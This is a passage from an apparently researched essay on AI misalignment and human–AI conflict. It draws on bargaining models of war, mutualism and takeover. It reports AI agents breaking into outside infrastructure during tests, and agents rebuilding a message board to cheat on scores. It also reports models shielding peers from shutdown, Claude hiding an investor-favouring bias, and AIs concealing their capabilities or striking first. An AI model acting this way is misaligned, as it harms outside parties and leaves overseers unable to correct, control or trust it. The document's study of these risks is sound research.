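When OpenAI later ran the puzzles with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold. OpenAI blames much of the problem on missing safeguards and on tasks that gave agents no acceptable way to stop. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* disputes the company's view that the problem is "mostly prosaic". Both could be right, because an ordinary fault in training becomes a much larger problem when hundreds of capable agents share it.

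Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error gave the models real access. A model that believed the instructions was not knowingly attacking anyone. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), however, Anthropic also blames "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

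### Whether models favour their own kind

An AI could rank people below other AIs without hating them. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and inferred from their choices what each model seemed to value. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Larger models gave more consistent answers, which the researchers took as a sign that real values were forming.

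In the same year, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that the preferences models express can change when only the layout of the question changes. Averaging over many versions of a question can produce a neat ranking even if no single answer is reliable. Choosing an outcome in answer to a question also does not show that a model would act to bring it about.

In another 2025 study, by Walter Laurito and colleagues, models chose between products, research papers and films, with one option described by a human and the other by a language model. The models chose the option with the AI-written description more often than human judges did. If companies use such models to choose suppliers or job applicants, people who write for themselves could lose out. But a model can favor a style regardless of who wrote the text, as a teacher may give higher marks to neat handwriting.

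Evidence that AI systems favour a particular company may be easier to find than evidence that they favour AI in general. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Evans, describes a test in which people asked Claude how likely the boom in AI investment was to collapse. Claude gave lower estimates to people who said they might invest in Anthropic, its maker, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI. It did not disclose this bias. The tests in which models shielded colleagues from shutdown also gave little evidence of a general preference for AI.

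### Telling a role from a lasting aim

*Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* suggests that hostile models switch roles in response to small cues, which would explain why they give hostile answers only some of the time. If so, changing the cues should change the behaviour. A model with a lasting aim should keep pursuing it under a new name, in a duller story and with a different style of prompt, provided that it could still gain the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better under its own name, which suggests that it was playing a role.

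Researchers can also keep the story the same and change what the model stands to gain. A model that was only following a script would give the same answer either way. The Claude models that graded refusals changed their grades when the consequence changed, which is the best evidence so far that a model was pursuing an outcome. It is not conclusive, because a model playing a principled rebel would also pay attention to consequences. A preference that appears in a single answer also may not last beyond it.

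Evidence of a lasting aim would be stronger if separate copies of a model pursued it without a prompt or messages from one another. OpenAI's agents come closest to this. After server repairs in early July wiped out their first message board, agents in new tests set up another within days and again looked for ways to cheat. A tendency to seek high scores therefore seems to be part of the model, although the hundredfold drop under ChatGPT's instructions suggests that it depends heavily on the setting.

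Retraining is a harder test of whether a model is playing a role or has a lasting aim. A role should fade when developers train the model to play a better one, as the hostile answers mostly did. A model with a lasting aim might behave well during retraining and return to its aim once it believed nobody was checking. To detect that, researchers need either situations the model cannot recognise as tests, which are getting harder to create, or a way to read its aims from the network. The persona patterns that Wang and colleagues found are a start on the second approach. A pattern that was active only in dramatic scenes would suggest a role, but a role would be a much less plausible explanation for a pattern that guided the model's choices through weeks of routine office work.

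None of this would show whether a model harmed someone out of hostility or as a means to another goal. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to give a model the chance to hurt someone when doing so would only set back its own goals, and see whether it took it.

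## Why parties that would gain from peace may still fight

An AI that is not hostile could still go to war with people. States have often fought over things they could have divided, even though both sides could foresee the loss of lives and wealth. The prospect of those losses did not keep them from fighting, so it is not enough reason to expect an AI to prefer trade.

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two sides that understand the costs of war do not agree on terms before fighting.

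Suppose an AI and humanity dispute 100 units of something both want, such as electricity. If they fight, the winner takes everything. Both sides know that the AI has a 60% chance of winning and that each side would lose 10 units by fighting. On average, war would leave the AI with 50 units (60 − 10) and people with 30 (40 − 10). The AI would therefore prefer any deal that gives it more than 50, and people would prefer any deal that gives the AI less than 70, since they would keep more than 30. Both sides would do better under any division between those limits than by going to war.

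These divisions make up the bargaining range, which is 20 units wide because the two sides would save 20 units between them by not fighting. The range exists even if neither side cares about the other, which is why some optimists expect a thoroughly misaligned AI to settle. They point out that most people care little about strangers and still rarely fight them.

### Goldstein's application to AI

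Simon Goldstein, who argued alongside Peter Salib for giving AIs legal rights, thinks the model gives less reason to expect peace than this suggests. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), he names three things that can prevent a deal: disagreement about who would win, shifts in power, and the lack of obvious limits that both sides would respect. He expects all three to be worse between humans and AIs than between states. By war he means any large, violent and sustained conflict fought for some goal, including a guerrilla campaign, so AIs could wage one without a government or an army.

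He considers only AIs roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker AIs would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. If 100 units were at stake, an AI that had a 99% chance of winning and would lose only one unit by fighting would reject any offer below 98. A deal would still be possible, but it would leave people almost nothing.

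Goldstein regards human-level power as a wide middle range of the power AI could have. If AI passes through that range within a few months, his model will apply only briefly, though possibly when people are deciding whether to fight.

### Disagreement about who would win

Now suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 80%, while people think it is 50%. The AI expects war to bring it 70 units, so it demands at least 70. People expect war to bring them 40, so they offer at most 60. No deal satisfies both, although at least one side's estimate must be wrong.

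No deal is possible when the disagreement is worth more than the combined losses from fighting. Here the estimates differ by 30 points, and the two sides would lose a total of 20 units to the fighting. If each side would lose 20, the AI would accept as little as 60 and people would offer up to 70, so they could reach a deal despite the same disagreement.

Fearon points out that when the two sides compare their evidence, each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and each knows this about the other. Proving an advantage can also destroy it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and a good plan, but they could not show the Russians the plan without spoiling it. An AI that could win by exploiting a flaw in people's software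 would have the same problem, because people would repair the flaw as soon as they saw it.

War can start even if both sides agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose people and an AI are dividing 100 units, and both think the AI would have a 60% chance of winning them all in a war. People would lose 10 units by fighting. They don't know whether the AI would lose 5 or 25, and think each equally likely. If they offer the AI 55 units, it will accept in either case, and they will keep 45. If they offer 35, it will accept only if it would lose 25 by fighting. People would keep 65 if it accepted and expect 30 if it fought, an average of 47.5. People who want the best average result will therefore offer 35 and accept an even chance of war.

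Goldstein gives several reasons to expect worse disagreements with AIs than with states. Rival armies often have a long record of fighting each other with familiar weapons, but nobody has fought a war against an AI. Such a war might be over computer networks instead of land, and germs that kill people don't harm computer chips. Nobody can work out an AI's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. Developers also know little about how an AI will pursue its goals, and AIs may act unpredictably in unfamiliar settings.

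These reasons show that the outcome would be hard to predict, but two equally ignorant sides may still agree. Goldstein recognises this and adds that AIs may analyse evidence differently, that both sides may bluff, and that people may be overconfident. The overconfidence argument is the most convincing, because it requires only one side to be badly wrong. People who think of AI as a docile tool might be certain they would win. They would then expect 90 units from war and offer at most 10, while an AI that correctly put its chance of winning at 60% would want at least 50.

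The argument about different methods is weaker. Today's language models learned from human writing, so their forecasts may not differ much from those of human analysts. In principle, each side should also treat the other's confidence as evidence and revise its own estimate. But Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis had lowered their estimate of their own chances because an opponent stood firm.

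### How a rise in AI power could make people strike first

Suppose the two sides divide 100 units this year and another 100 next year. The AI would have a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance next year. Each side loses 10 units if they fight, and the winner of a war this year takes both years' units.

If people attack now, they can expect 70% of 200, less 10, which is 130. If they wait, a war next year would be worth nothing to them (10 − 10), so the AI would not need to offer them anything then. The AI could offer at most this year's 100 units to keep the peace this year, so people would do better by attacking now.

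War now would bring people 130 units over the two years and the AI 50, so both would do better with a deal that gave people 140 and the AI 60. But people could get 140 only if the AI handed over 40 next year, when it would no longer have any reason to. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

The motive to strike depends on how far the AI's chances rise.

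| AI's chance of winning next year | Most that people can get by waiting | What people expect from attacking now |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 160 | 130 |
| 50% | 140 | 130 |
| 60% | 130 | 130 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 |

In this example, neither side is hostile or mistaken about the other's strength or aims, and people do not expect an attack. Fearon writes that the weakening side strikes because it "fears the peace it will have to accept". In Saklakov's model, by contrast, people shut the AI down first because the AI would gain by seizing control. An AI that foresaw a human attack might strike first or hide how quickly it was improving.

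Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power can explain preventive wars, surprise attacks and wars over strategic territory, even when both sides know everything relevant. Separately, he describes how states may fight because guarding against an enemy indefinitely may cost more than trying to eliminate it. People might come to think the same way about permanently monitoring an AI they distrusted.

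Goldstein expects the balance of power to shift faster with AI than with states because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs can help build better AIs. He cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attack meant to prevent such a shift. Mohseni also expects commitment problems during the change from AI that depends on people to AI that does not.

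Some bargains would shift power between the parties. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. An off switch raises the same difficulty, because an AI that accepted one would give people a way to extract further concessions.

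Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over an AI's right to improve itself, because even limited improvement would shift power a little. He may be too pessimistic, since he himself reports that Fearon's later work found that rational parties may be able to bargain through gradual shifts in power. People could give an AI more computing power in small amounts and renegotiate after each one. This would fail if a small amount could produce a sudden jump in the AI's ability.

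Peace is even harder to reach when attacking first gives an advantage. Suppose the AI has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 45% chance if people attack first. For neither side to gain by attacking, a deal would have to give the AI at least 65 units and people at least 45, but only 100 are available. Fearon doubts that this advantage has often been large enough to rule out peace by itself. The European powers that went to war in 1914 had previously been at peace with the same weapons.

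History also suggests that a shift in power seldom leads to war by itself. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not try to keep its monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union. One likely reason is that war also harms the side that starts it. In the two-year example, people would rather wait if war did them more than 40 units of damage. But an early strike against an AI might mean only shutting down some data centres and losing their services. People could therefore have the strongest motive to strike while AI was still weak, and the AI would then have the most reason to hide its progress.

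### Keeping a war limited

Once a war has started, both sides may want to limit it without knowing where the limits are. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 40 units if both fight a limited war and 10 if both fight a total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 30. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma that he and Salib used, each side does best by doing what the other does. Holding back is worthwhile only if the other side is more likely than not to hold back too.

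The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems with focal points, choices that stand out to everyone. If players win a prize for guessing the same positive number, they tend to pick 1. In war, a coastline or the line between nuclear and ordinary weapons can be a focal point for limiting the fighting. Such limits usually work because each side has something similar to lose, as when both have cities that the other could bomb.

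Goldstein thinks many of these limits would be missing in a war with AI. AIs might have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in return for AIs sparing human ones. Their data centres might be in human cities, so an attack on the data centres would also kill people living nearby.

This is a better explanation of how a war could escalate than of why one would start. Fearon doubts that two parties would go to war merely because they had failed to coordinate, since they could talk to each other first. The prospect of a war without limits could even help prevent one. If each side stood to lose 30 units in a war instead of 10, the AI, which put its chance of winning at 80%, would settle for 50 units, and the humans, who put the AI's chance at 50%, would offer up to 80, so the two could reach a deal.

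### Testing Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreement, Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, research into how networks work, war games, and AIs that analyse evidence as people do. These would help in the case where one side estimates 80% and the other 50%, but not in the two-year example, where both sides already know the odds. They could also start a war by revealing that a jump from 30% to 90% was coming. Similarly, in Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for years and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of them.

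Limiting the growth of AI capabilities deals with that problem directly. In the two-year example, people have no reason to attack if they can keep the AI's chance next year below 60%. Fearon adds that a rising power may gain by limiting its own strength, because this can prevent an attack on it. An AI might therefore accept such limits willingly. But the model treats humanity as one party. In practice, a company or government that broke the limits would gain an advantage over those that kept them. People would also still need good measurements to detect the violation.

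Goldstein also wants AIs to resemble humans more. He suggests giving them bodies, separating civilian AIs from military ones, or granting them a territory such as Antarctica. With a territory, the two sides could fight over its borders instead of trying to destroy each other. But land with its own power stations and factories would also make AIs stronger, so granting it could cause the kind of shift in power that people fear.

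A less demanding proposal adapts an idea that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955. The two sides would publish "price lists" of what they would destroy in response to an attack. These might match each human city with a group of computers that people would destroy if the city were destroyed. The computers already exist, so people would not have to give anything up. But the threat would do little to deter an AI that had copies of itself elsewhere.

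Political participation is the most ambitious remedy. Goldstein would make AIs citizens of existing democracies or help them found a democratic state of their own, because democracies almost never fight each other. The economist Henry Farber and the political scientist Joanne Gowa found that this pattern held only after 1945, when many democracies were allied against the Soviet Union, so a shared enemy may explain part of it. Also, if every copy of a model had a vote, its owner could win an election by buying computers to run more copies. A cap on AI votes would prevent this, but it would also give AIs less influence and therefore less reason to prefer politics to war.

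An AI state would also work against another of his proposals, to make it harder for AIs to act together by giving them different designs and loyalties to different countries. He also recommends more trade, which would give both sides more to lose, and less contempt for AIs. Most of the hostility he describes comes from humans. Leaders might blame AIs for lost jobs and attack them as a diversion, and some people might enjoy seeing AIs suffer because they regard them as outsiders.

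### Whether AIs could prove that they will keep a promise

At least in principle, people can inspect an AI's program in a way that states cannot inspect each other's intentions. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies games between agents that can read each other's programs. In a simple case, a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so a program that cheats gets no cooperation and cannot exploit it. More flexible programs cooperate whenever they can prove that the other program will too.

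This could let AIs make promises in a way that states cannot. But Critch and colleagues call the outcomes of even single games counterintuitive and poorly understood. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language models playing such games both cooperated and deceived.

A large network is also much harder to read than a short program. People would need to know that the AI they had inspected was the one running, and that it could not alter itself later. An AI, in turn, cannot inspect the program of a parliament. Proofs of this kind might therefore do more to help AIs make deals with one another, including deals against people, than to help people and AIs make deals. An AI that could bind itself to a promise could also bind itself to a threat. Hammond and colleagues add that bargaining can fail because each side gains by keeping secrets,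 so more capable AI would not necessarily solve the problem.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a similar problem between states: how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. Breaking a public promise would damage its reputation, but that loss might seem trivial compared with the gains from permanent dominance. Its aims might also change once it could achieve dominance. Changing aims may be a worse problem for AI, since developers regularly replace their models and a new model might not keep its predecessor's promises.

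What Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees would be more convincing. These are steps that make the promise very hard or impossible to break. For example, an AI might leave people in sole control of the factories that make its chips.

They also find that reassurance is easier when rivals are unsure what will happen. In the two-year example, suppose people think the AI's chance of winning might jump to 90% or stay at 30%. They will prefer to wait if they think the jump is less than 50% likely. Uncertainty about AI can therefore prevent a war as well as cause one.

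People have to make believable promises too. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers offering rewards to misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over, in return for help against more dangerous ones. An AI that doubted people's word would need a more generous offer. In the original bargain, the AI would accept 50 units paid immediately. If it thought people were 80% likely to pay later, and expected nothing otherwise, they would have to promise it 62.5 units, or all 100 if it thought they were only 50% likely to pay. Since people would give up at most 70, a deal is possible only if the AI thinks they are at least about 71% likely to pay.

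### Evidence that would help to settle the question

Researchers could study much of this before any AI is strong enough to fight a war. They could ask AIs and human experts to predict the results of the same hacking contests and military exercises. If the predictions usually agreed, Goldstein's worry that AIs and humans would analyse evidence differently would be much weaker. Researchers could also frequently measure the skills that matter in a conflict to see whether they improve in jumps or smoothly. Smooth improvement would leave time to renegotiate.

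Promises are harder to test. Researchers could let a model make a deal in a simulation, then make it much stronger and remove any penalty for breaking its word. But a model that kept the deal might have done so because it recognised the test. In a better experiment, one team would train some models to keep their promises after gaining power and others to break them, and a second team would try to tell them apart without seeing how they had been trained. If the second team could do this reliably, even with models trained to hide the difference, AIs would have an advantage over states in making peace. If it could not, people would have to judge an AI's promises by what it would gain from breaking them, much as states judge each other's.

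## What happens once AI no longer needs humans

An AI has less to lose by breaking a promise to people as they become less useful to it and less able to hurt it. At present AI depends almost completely on people, who build its chips, run its power stations and mend its cables. If machines took over that work, people would lose much of their leverage, which is their ability to withhold things from an AI or harm it.

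Mohseni concludes that mutualism between people and AI could survive this change only if the AI cared about people. Bargaining guarantees people only what they would get if bargaining failed, which may be much less than they had before AI existed. In the earlier example of a dispute over 100 units of electricity, people would accept anything above 30, because they expected a war to leave them with 30. If they had owned all 100 before the AI arrived, they could still lose most of it in a peaceful deal that both sides preferred to war.

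### How long trade protects people

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land and energy. The outcome depends mainly on four quantities:

- Capability, κ (kappa), is how much the AI achieves of its own goal with each unit of resources.
- Independence, θ (theta), is the fraction of that productivity the AI keeps if people stop helping it. At 0 it can do nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
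- x_h is the share of resources that would leave people exactly as well off as they were before AI.
- Care, α (alpha), is the weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 (none) to 1 (nothing else matters to it).

People may need fewer resources than they had before, because AI could improve their crops, medicines and machines. If AI made the resources people use ten times as productive, x_h would be 0.1.

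Suppose there are 100 units of resources, κ is 10, and the AI doesn't care about people. If θ is 0.6, the AI would achieve 600 by taking everything and working alone (100 × 10 × 0.6). If it gave people 10 units and they kept helping, it would achieve 900 (90 × 10). It would do better than working alone as long as it gave them less than 40 units. People need only 10, so any amount from 10 up to 40 would work for both sides.

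If θ rises to 0.95, the AI would achieve 950 alone, so it would give people at most 5 units in any deal, less than the 10 they need.

People must also receive enough to keep them and their institutions working, or they cannot help the AI. Trade can therefore leave both sides better off only while θ is below 1 minus the larger of x_h and the share that sustains human work. In the example, the limit is 0.9 if people can keep working on 10 units or fewer. The limit is the same for a more capable AI, because it achieves more both with people and without them.

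Neither comparative advantage nor competition between AIs for human partners removes the limit. Comparative advantage implies that people still add something, so θ is below 1, but what they add must be worth more than the share they need. If AIs compete for human partners at a θ of 0.95, they might bid the payment up to 5 units, but no higher.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI that can wait longer or act faster could give them only enough to keep them working, unless they would get more by refusing. In Mohseni's example, x_h is one third, and θ rises as the AI gains capability, independence and bargaining power. A deal that benefits both sides remains possible until θ reaches about 0.67, but people become worse off than they were before AI once θ reaches about 0.34.

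Some people would keep their leverage longer than others. In another of his calculations, 5% of the population controls something the AI cannot do without, such as the chip supply. This group stays better off than before AI until θ reaches about 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. Everyone else needs an AI with an α of about 0.81 to be better off when θ is only 0.5. The difference comes from his assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict.

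People who added nothing to an AI's work could still protect themselves if they could do enough damage in a fight. If they needed 10% of all resources and could destroy 20% of what a fully independent AI could produce, the AI would do better to let them have the 10%. But if the AI became ten times as productive and the damage people could do stayed the same, they could destroy only 2% of its output, and it would do better to fight. Even while it lasted, such a peace would not be mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people did not exist.

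### Partners that biology kept and dropped

Some very unequal partnerships have lasted a long time. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, descend from free-living bacteria and have lived inside other cells for well over a billion years. But a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do its essential work. Americans similarly stopped relying on horses once engines could pull loads.

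Mohseni argues that unequal partnerships last if the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. Most mitochondrial genes have moved into the host cell's nucleus, which gives the host control over how mitochondria reproduce. Farmers likewise decide how many sheep there are and which ones breed. People could survive under AI on similar terms, but those who hope for a partnership with AI presumably don't want it to control them the way farmers control sheep.

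A weaker partner can also protect itself if it can withhold something the other needs. Soybean plants, for example, reduce the oxygen supply to root bacteria that stop providing nitrogen.

These cases do not prove a general law. Unlike a microbe, which cannot grow fond of its mitochondrion, people can grow fond of horses. *But why would the AI kill us* points out that the horses that outlived their economic use are still here because some people like having them around.

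### How much an AI would have to care

When θ is 1, anything an AI leaves to people sets back its own goal, so it needs some other reason to leave them anything. Mohseni calculates how much the AI would have to care about people to leave them something.

He counts all resources as 1 and measures human welfare on a scale from 0 to 1. Each extra unit of resources adds less welfare than the one before, and on the curve he chose, people stood at about 0.632 before AI. Restoring them to that level costs the AI κx_h of its own output. The AI multiplies this loss by 1 − α and the human gain by α, so it will pay only if

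α × 0.632 > (1 − α) × κx_h

This means that α must be greater than κx_h/(κx_h + 0.632).

If κ = 10 and x_h = 0.1, the AI must give up 1 unit of output. When α is 0.5, it values that loss at 0.5 and the human gain at about 0.32, so it refuses. When α is 0.7, it values the loss at 0.3 and the gain at about 0.44, so it agrees. The AI switches from refusing to agreeing when α reaches about 0.61.

The table shows how the threshold changes as the AI becomes more capable. In the last column, people learn to live on less at the same rate.

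| Capability κ | Care needed if x_h stays at 0.1 | Care needed if x_h falls in step (x_h = 1/κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

These figures are minimums. If the AI had all the bargaining power and x_h were 0.1, it would need an α of about 0.73 when κ is 10 and 0.96 when κ is 100.

The middle column approaches 1 only if the AI's goals are insatiable, which Mohseni takes to mean that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth ever more to it relative to its worth to people. Bostrom's AI that calculates digits of pi might fit this description, but an AI that wants ten excellent violins would not. Mohseni solved the model for 294 combinations of settings in which the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could do people great harm. The median α required was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal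 grew with its capability and 0.51 if it did not.

He doubts that x_h could keep falling as it does in the last column, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far. An AI with an open-ended goal can use any additional resources it gets.

The numbers also depend on the units used to measure the AI's output. If the units are ten times as large, a κ of 100 becomes 10 and the care required falls from 0.94 to 0.61, although neither the AI nor its behaviour has changed. An α of 0.94 therefore doesn't mean "94% aligned", and nobody could test a real model against that figure. The upward trend in the care required is the same in any fixed units.

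### Whether AIs would ever have enough

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big*, gives a commercial reason to expect insatiable AIs. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that can cure cancer, and training on ever harder problems rewards persistence. He adds that a lazy AI might find that the easiest course is to build a hard-working one to serve it.

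His argument makes it likely that some AIs will be very persistent, but an AI can be persistent at a task without having a limitless goal. Stockfish, the chess program he uses as an example, keeps trying to win the game it is playing but has no goal beyond it.

Even so, one insatiable AI might be enough to shrink people's share. Mohseni considers several AIs that each give people part of what they have and grow in proportion to what they keep. If even one of them cares too little, it keeps more and grows faster than the generous ones, and people's share eventually falls to x_h or below. To stop this, somebody would have to penalise the selfish AI, as with the harmful variants discussed earlier.

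### Whether an AI would bother to harm people

An AI that no longer needed people might also have no reason to hurt them. Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier but less important. He compares people without influence to hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies might have a reason to fight them.

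Barnett considers the objection that people would be like wild animals, which die when someone clears a forest. He replies that people can negotiate, and that they might enhance their abilities to keep up with AI. AIs might also adopt a norm of protecting the less capable, because each of them could one day be weaker than newer models, much as young people have a reason to support protections for the old.

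His argument is strong against the fear that AIs would kill people to stop them from interfering, but weaker where people have something AIs want. Hunter-gatherers have lost most of their land to people who had little to fear from them. In 1997 and 2002, for example, Botswana's government moved San families out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, where their ancestors had hunted for thousands of years.

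Mohseni accepts that people would keep what they had if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. But people could lose what they had without a war, because an AI could outbid them for land and energy.

He also considers people who want both to live comfortably and to be able to correct an AI. Suppose control accounts for 30% of what they value, and they would correct a fully controlled AI half the time. By his formula, the AI needs an α of at least 0.625 to accept their control, even if its own goal is modest and completely satisfied. If their oversight were so poor that they corrected it only one time in ten, an α of 0.25 would be enough. Better oversight therefore requires a more caring AI, because the AI gives up more by submitting to it.

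A critic in the discussion below Barnett's essay objects that a peaceful bargain with a ruthless AI could amount to extortion. The AI might demand money not to release a plague, and people would be wise to pay, but five minutes later it or another AI could demand far more. Barnett replies that AIs would create so much wealth that people would probably still be better off than if AI had never existed, and could expect a comfortable retirement. In Mohseni's model, that is true only if people keep some leverage or the AI cares about them, because otherwise it would have no reason to share its wealth, however much it created.

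### The price of sparing people

An AI could let people live while giving up very little of the Sun's energy, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, although growing their food takes much more.

Yudkowsky gives most of these figures himself, but replies that needing few resources to keep humans alive doesn't give an AI a reason to do it, just as Arnault's fortune gives him no reason to part with $77. An AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system. He is right about an AI that doesn't care about humans at all, since it wouldn't give up even a tiny amount of resources for their sake. But the fewer resources humans need, the less an AI has to care in order to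 provide them, so it matters whether an AI might care slightly.

Nate Soares and Paul Christiano argued about this in 2023. Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us* to explain why a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone. In the comments, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, not 99%. He thought killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mostly by saving time. If AIs built industry as fast as they could, they would wreck the climate, and keeping the Earth habitable might slow them down by about a month.

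Christiano put a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year. Humanity would willingly spend more than that on many causes that don't benefit it, and he gave the examples of protecting the environment and respecting gods that the people paying are fairly sure don't exist. An AI's preferences will probably be messy too, so he saw no reason to be confident that it would care less than that about the civilisation that made it.

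He thought AIs were more likely to kill humans for reasons other than indifference. AIs at war with one another might be unable to accept even a short delay. A weak AI might carry out threats, or kill people because it could not otherwise make sure they were harmless. Some AIs might have particular plans for the Earth, and others "may just not like humans very much", which is the only one of these reasons that resembles hostility.

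Soares replied that his post was only about AIs that were completely indifferent. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but he expected that this care would not extend to the people who actually exist. People with enough power to preserve nature might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals, which might leave little of nature as it is today. An AI might similarly replace people with an improved imitation, which Soares would not count as survival. He also doubted that AIs would fight long wars over resources, because he expected one of them to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

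Christiano and Soares agree about what a wholly indifferent AI with total power would do, and neither thinks a takeover would be acceptable if humans survived it. They disagree about how likely an AI is to care slightly about humans, and whether that care would be directed at real people. Mohseni's model includes a version of Soares's worry. If an AI cares about a measurable stand-in that tracks human welfare only half as closely as it should, an α of 0.94 has the same effect as one of about 0.89.

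### What slight care could buy

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and he puts the chance of extinction in that case at about 25%. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. Some of that motive might come from outside incentives, for example if an AI expected to meet aliens who would reward it for sparing people.

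AIs that cared slightly about humans could still fail to protect them if the AIs were impatient, were racing each other, or never got around to such a minor priority. Slight care might also save lives but little else. For example, an AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. One reader who followed the same reasoning thought there was only a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little, and nearly all of that chance came from AIs caring for the sake of trade with aliens.

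In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, another reader argues that caring slightly about something is different from spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. A billionth of everything an AI could eventually reach might be a whole galaxy, and an AI that slightly preferred a universe with people in it might still prefer the galaxy.

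Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of care, in which an agent will give up a billionth of its resources even after learning how rich it is. He points out that few people would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy.

The two kinds of care lead to very different results in Mohseni's formula, which neither side in this exchange uses. Suppose people need a billionth of all resources to be as well off as before. If κ is 100, an α of less than one in a million is enough. If κ is a trillion, α must be above 0.999. An AI that wants more as its reach grows moves from the first case towards the second, while an AI with the kind of care Greenblatt describes keeps giving people that share. Christiano's optimism and Mohseni's pessimism are compatible because the two assume different things about what AIs will want.

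### Relying on law

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) proposes a way to protect people that doesn't depend on their being useful or on AIs caring about them. A retiree choosing a country to live in has few skills to offer and doesn't much mind what the locals value. She wants low prices, people she likes and safety from theft. Hanson thinks people will be in her position once robots are vastly more capable than they are. People could then live comfortably on income from their property if the robots obeyed the law. He is most hopeful if robots apply the same law to people as to each other.

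A shared law could give even an uncaring AI a reason to leave people alone, because robbing them might weaken the rules that protect its own property. But the powerful can sometimes deny one group the law's protection while keeping it for everyone else. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 federal troops drove out most of the remaining Cherokee. Settlers still trusted American property law when dealing with one another.

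The San did better. In 2006 Botswana's High Court ruled that the government had wrongly removed them from the reserve, and some of them went home. They could not have forced the government to let them back, so they depended on judges who ruled against their own government and on officials who at least partly complied.

Barnett's critic thinks AIs might lack this habit of obedience. Most police officers and judges follow the rules without calculating what they could gain by breaking them, and they restrain the few who do calculate. If every AI calculated, those enforcing the law would need watching as much as everyone else. Barnett replies that people adopted property and contracts because they worked, not out of instinct, and that rational AIs would do the same. That is a good reason to expect AIs to have laws, but they would gain little by extending those laws to people who had nothing to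 offer.

Mohseni argues that once people have no leverage, only another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself could enforce a law on their behalf. The other AI would have to care about people, and the constraint would be a form of alignment. He recommends building such constraints while people can still halt AI development, because later they would have to bargain from a weaker position.

Hanson's proposal could still make alignment easier, because it is much easier to check whether an AI has paid its rent than whether it wishes people well. But a law-abiding AI could bid up the price of land until people could no longer afford food on their retirement income, or lobby to change the law.

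### What researchers could measure

AI's independence from people is the easiest of these quantities to measure. Mohseni recommends tracking both what AI systems can do and how much of the labour, chips and power they need still depends on people. Engineers could estimate how long data centres and chip factories would keep running if everyone stopped work, and which undone jobs would halt them first. If they would run for only a few days, people would still have a lot of leverage.

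Capability tests may become less informative. Mohseni shows that even an aligned AI may gain by hiding its abilities if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. A low test score would then not be evidence of weakness, nor would concealment be evidence of bad intentions. Dependence on human labour, such as a power station's need for engineers, is harder to hide.

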